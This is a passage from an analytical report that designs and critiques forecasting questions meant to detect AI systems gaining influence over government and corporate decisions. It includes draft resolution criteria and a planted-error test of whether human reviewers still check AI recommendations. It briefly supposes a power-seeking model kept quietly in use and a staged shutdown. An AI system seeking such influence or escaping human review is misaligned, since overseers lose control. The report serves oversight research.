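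AI's share of GDP is harder to fake, because statisticians combine data from many companies. Its lag is medium because official accounts take time to compile and revise. Its wording rates only fair because the answer depends on whether the measure uses dollars or adjusts for quality, as Korinek and McKelvey's estimates show. Attribution is poor because growth in AI's share could enrich shareholders without AI systems deciding anything. A No would also be weak evidence that AI isn't gaining influence. If AI becomes much cheaper, its share of GDP could stay flat while it makes far more decisions.

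Political spending by AI companies is easy to define if the question names the companies and filings. The lag is short in the United States, where lobbying reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. The spending is only moderately hard to hide, because some nonprofit groups can spend on politics without naming their donors. It is also poor evidence of influence by AI systems themselves, since people, as far as anyone knows, choose where the money goes. A No is almost no evidence that AI systems aren't gaining influence, because they could gain it in ministries that no AI company had ever lobbied.

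### Three executives and a chief officer's job

EX50 comes closest to Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. It began with an expert's idea that AI might act autonomously in "helping to run" a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The finished question runs to 2050 and can resolve yes only if three current or former executives of S&P 500 companies say that AI does 90% of a top job as it existed at their company in 2022.

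The question sets a very high bar for AI but requires very little evidence. If AI did half of every top executive's job across the whole index, the answer would still be No. But if each company has eight top executives, about 4,000 current executives could supply the evidence, and former executives count too. If one in a thousand of the current executives exaggerated enough, there would be four statements, and the question needs only three. The criteria don't say whether the three executives have to describe the same company.

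The 90% is also hard to check. Suppose AI does nine of a finance chief's ten duties, and she does the tenth, deciding which businesses to buy and sell. By a count of duties, AI does 90% of her job, but she may still make most of the decisions that matter. The comparison with 2022 will get harder too, since an executive who was 50 that year would be 78 in 2050.

EX50 can also resolve Yes if research productivity rises above its 1930 level. Research productivity is growth in the economy's overall efficiency divided by the effective number of researchers. In another question, McCaslin and colleagues put its decline since 1930 at about 5% a year, so a return to the old level would be an enormous change. Such a rise would not show that AI was running any company, and the criterion doesn't require AI to have caused it.

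These problems explain the poor ratings for wording and resistance to faking. Attribution is rated fair because the executives would at least be describing decisions that AI made. The lag could be long because nobody has to ask executives about this or publish their answers, and a No is weak evidence for the same reason. Superforecasters ranked EX50 12th of 23 questions by how informative it would be about extinction, not influence.

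The experts also suggested two more direct signs: an AI system that founds and runs a major company without any humans, and one that substantially runs the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange. McCaslin and colleagues didn't finish writing criteria for either. Both would be easier to recognise than AI doing 90% of a job, but neither would be much of an early sign.

### Surveys, exclusions and shutdowns

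The reliance survey, ZZ37, asks people about their own lives, so the answers could arrive within weeks. Its wording is fair because the main statements are clear, but the question doesn't name a survey. Attribution is also fair because someone who follows an AI system's advice on nearly every important decision has given it influence, though its developer may have shaped the advice. Resistance to faking and the value of a No are both limited because people can misjudge their own reliance and bots can fill in online forms.

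For CX30, people would notice quickly if they couldn't access their savings, but a loosely worded question could resolve Yes because of an internet filter. Attribution is poor because a government could order the exclusion and use AI only to carry it out. Resistance to hiding is fair because a bank could hide the software's role more easily than the frozen accounts. A No would be weak evidence about influence, because software could make most of a country's lending decisions without locking anyone out.

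ZA50 rates slightly better on attribution because the behaviour must be autonomous. Its other ratings are low because the wording might count tests and routine retirements, and because a Yes requires the developer to act and then disclose the action. A developer could also stage a shutdown to advertise a powerful model.

### What inspectors already publish

The planted-error test is easy to word because testers know how many errors they inserted and can count how many of them reviewers caught. Results could be ready within weeks, and surprise tests run by outsiders would be hard to fake. The test is only moderately good at showing who gained influence, because inattentive reviewers might have handed it to the software's maker or to the official who set its rules. If the catch rate stayed high, though, that would be good evidence that people were still checking.

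Inspectors publish records that are close to this but not the same. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes reports that compare Utah's prescription software with physicians case by case and sort disagreements by risk to patients. These reports show where the two differ, but not how many planted errors the physicians would catch. The Australian disability agency's annual report will have to describe the kinds of automated decisions that its chief executive found to be wrong, but the law doesn't require a count, so a resolver couldn't calculate a rate.

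Auditors can also measure the errors that get through. Brennan and colleagues cite an Australian National Audit Office review of the system that calculates pensions. The review estimated underpayments of A$1.33 billion and overpayments of A$3.67 billion over three years. These figures are useful evidence of the system's accuracy, but nobody could tell how well staff were checking it without also knowing how many errors they had caught.

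Airport security shows that governments can run planted-error tests. Software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them, and undercover testers carry banned items through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that American testers had got banned items through in 67 of 70 attempts. The public learned this from a leak, so a question about such tests should require an agreement to publish the results before testing starts. A resolver can't rely on any of these records for AI recommendations now and would have to arrange the test.

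### Question one: trained models in Australian government

The three strongest candidates are laws, agent spending and planted errors. They rate higher than the others on the most important criteria, and each is about who makes decisions. Australia suits the question about laws because its agencies need express legal authority before a system can make decisions under legislation.

**Will an Australian federal agency let a machine-learning system make discretionary decisions about people without prior approval by the end of 2029?**

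| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Software in which a model trained on data determines the outcome. Software that only follows rules people wrote in full does not count |
| Decision | Grants, refuses, reduces or ends a person's federal payment, service, licence or visa, using a discretion or an evaluative judgment |
| Approval | No official approves the individual decision before it takes effect |
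| Threshold | Legal authority in force, and at least 10,000 such decisions within any 12 months from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2029 |
| Source | The Federal Register of Legislation for the authority. Agency websites, annual reports, answers to Parliament and Auditor-General reports for the rest |
| Disclosure window | Evidence published by December 31, 2030 |
| Resolver | A majority of three named administrative lawyers who do not work for the agencies or their suppliers |
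| Fallback | Archived copies if a page disappears. Annul if an agency confirms the decisions but nobody can establish what kind of software made them. Otherwise, No if the evidence falls short |

Suppose an agency requires officials to click "accept" on every decision but forbids them to change the outcome, much as in aged care. The draft question would resolve No because an official approved each decision. The approval rule needs another sentence: "A person who may not change the outcome does not count as approving it."

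Suppose a trained model reads doctors' letters to decide which circumstances apply to each person, and a decision tree written by officials then supplies the outcome. Lawyers might disagree about whether the model or the tree determines the outcome. The definition of a system should instead read: "Software counts if a different output from its trained model could change the decision while the person's evidence stayed the same." This case would then resolve Yes, which seems right, since somebody could lose their support because the model misread a letter. A model that only sorted the letters by language would not count.

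### Question two: purchases that nobody approved

For agent spending, the author would have to recruit companies and raise money for the audit before opening the question. A trial audit of purchases in 2027 would show whether the threshold is sensible.

**Will AI agents make more than 5% of purchases, by value, without human approval at 40 named companies in 2029?**

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Agent | Software that uses a trained model to choose a product, supplier, quantity or delivery date |
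| Purchase | A payment to an outside supplier for goods or services, excluding wages, taxes and financial investments |
| Approval | A person can see the order and reject it before it becomes binding. A standing permission does not count |
| Threshold | More than 5% of the 40 companies' combined purchases from January 1 to December 31, 2029 |
| Source | A named audit firm, paid from a fund the companies do not control, which checks a random sample of purchases against system logs |
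| Disclosure window | Report published by September 30, 2030 |
| Resolver | A named professor of accounting with no financial interest in the companies or in AI developers |
| Fallback | A second named firm if the first withdraws. Annul if fewer than 30 companies supply complete records by the deadline. If 30 to 39 do, use their combined total |

If a manager approves 3,000 orders with a single click, the draft would treat all of them as approved because she could see and reject each one. But nobody has meaningfully reviewed them. The approval rule should require the system log to show that a person opened each order before approving it. A manager could still open orders without reading them, but opening each one would at least take the company time.

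The question could also resolve Yes because of a single contract in which an agent chose only the delivery dates. Suppose the 40 companies spent $100 billion in total, including $6 billion on a copper contract for which people negotiated the supplier and price. That contract alone would push the figure to 6%. The definition of an agent should therefore cover only software that chooses the product or supplier. This leaves out some real influence over quantities, but it excludes software that only schedules deliveries.

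The companies would be volunteers, and those most dependent on agents might refuse to take part. A No would therefore be good evidence about the 40 companies and weaker evidence about the economy.

### Question three: errors that reviewers miss

The planted-error question needs an office that uses AI recommendations and will agree to two tests. The question writer would name the office in the title.

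**Will reviewers at the named benefits office catch a share of planted errors at least 15 percentage points lower in 2029 than in 2027?**

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Planted error | An AI recommendation for an invented applicant that two independent specialists agree is wrong under the office's rules |
| Caught | A reviewer rejects or corrects the recommendation within 30 days |
| Threshold | A fall of at least 15 percentage points between tests of 200 errors each, matched for difficulty |
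| Source | A university team that chooses the errors and publishes both results, whatever they are |
| Disclosure window | 2027 result before the question opens, and 2029 result by June 30, 2030 |
| Resolver | A named statistician outside the office and the university |
| Fallback | A second named team if the first can't finish. Annul if the office closes or refuses the second test |

If reviewers caught 80% of the errors in 2027 and 65% in 2029, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. The margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points, or wider if a few reviewers handled most of the cases. Using invented applicants instead of real ones keeps the errors from harming real people, as long as the office blocks any payments to the invented ones.

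Suppose the office adds a second AI program between the tests, and it removes 120 of the 200 errors before anyone sees them. Reviewers then catch 40 of the remaining 80. The catch rate could be 20% (40 of 200), 50% (40 of 80) or 80% (160 of 200, including the program's catches). The draft doesn't specify which rate to use, so it should add: "Testers insert all 200 errors after the last automated check." The question is about how well people check, even though the second program may well make the office more accurate.

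The office might also stop reviewing every case and check a random 10%. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that Doctronic's pilot in Utah will do this after its supervised phase. If the benefits office's reviewers checked 20 of the 200 planted errors and caught 16, they would have caught 80% of the errors they reviewed but only 8% of the total. The rule should count unreviewed errors as missed. The question would then detect both careless reviewing and a decision to review less.

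### What several indicators can show together

Each of the three questions misses influence that another indicator could detect. The table also includes the reliance survey because none of the three questions covers people's private lives.

| What happens | Law | Agent spending | Planted errors | Reliance survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials approve whatever software recommends | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
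| A retailer's agents choose its suppliers | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A new law lets a trained model refuse visas | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| People let a chatbot make their personal decisions | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Software leaves good options off a shortlist | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The table is based on the assumption that each change happens in the office, companies or country named in the question. Nothing here detects agenda control, but testers could adapt the planted-error test by removing a strong bid from a shortlist and recording whether anyone notices. Neither the questions in the table nor ZA50 would detect a developer quietly keeping a power-seeking model in use.

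Agreement between indicators can be strong evidence, but only if they don't depend on the same source. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems now make most of a country's important administrative decisions. Each of her two indicators has a 60% chance of a Yes if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. A Yes from one raises her forecast to 25%. If the indicators' errors are independent, a Yes from both raises it to 50%. If both rely on the same minister's speech, her forecast should stay at 25% after the second Yes.

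EX50 and EX30 could have this problem because both accept executives' statements. Three executives who wanted to promote their company's AI could say it does 90% of the purchasing chief's job, which might resolve EX50. If they added it handles 40% of purchasing, they would resolve EX30 too. An audit of the purchases would be a much better second source than another interview.

More indicators also mean more false alarms. If nine independent indicators each had a 20% chance of a false Yes, the chance of at least one false Yes would be 87% even if AI had no unusual influence. With the same 60% chance of a true Yes, learning only that at least one of the nine had resolved Yes would raise the forecast from 10% to about 11%. Learning that at least two of three independent indicators had resolved Yes would raise it to about 41%. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance how many indicators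 have to agree, rather than pick out the alarming ones afterward.

The three complete questions use different evidence, but they could still share a weakness. If one firm audited the companies' purchases and ran the planted-error tests, a mistake in how it defined human review could distort both results. Using separate teams would cost more, but it would make agreement between the two results more convincing.
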